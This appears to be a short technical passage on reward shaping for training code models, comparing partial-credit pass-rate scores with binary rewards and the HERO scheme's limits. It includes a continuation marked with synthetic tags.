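When the finer score is the pass rate, adding already sets a limit. With $w = 0.9$ and ten tests, a full pass scores 1 and no failure scores more than 0.09. HERO's limits matter because a learned score, unlike a pass rate, can be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. (The gate for software changes does something else, since it removes partial credit from attempts that break existing behaviour.)

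Even a strict limit on each attempt doesn't guarantee that the better approach earns more on average. With $w = 0.9$, A still has a higher expected reward than B if B works less than about 5% of the time. After a switch to the binary reward, B has the higher expected reward at any success probability above zero, but this only helps if the model still tries B. Each training step on the pass rate before the switch can make the model less likely to try B, so a long warm-up may remove the approach that the binary reward was supposed to reinforce.
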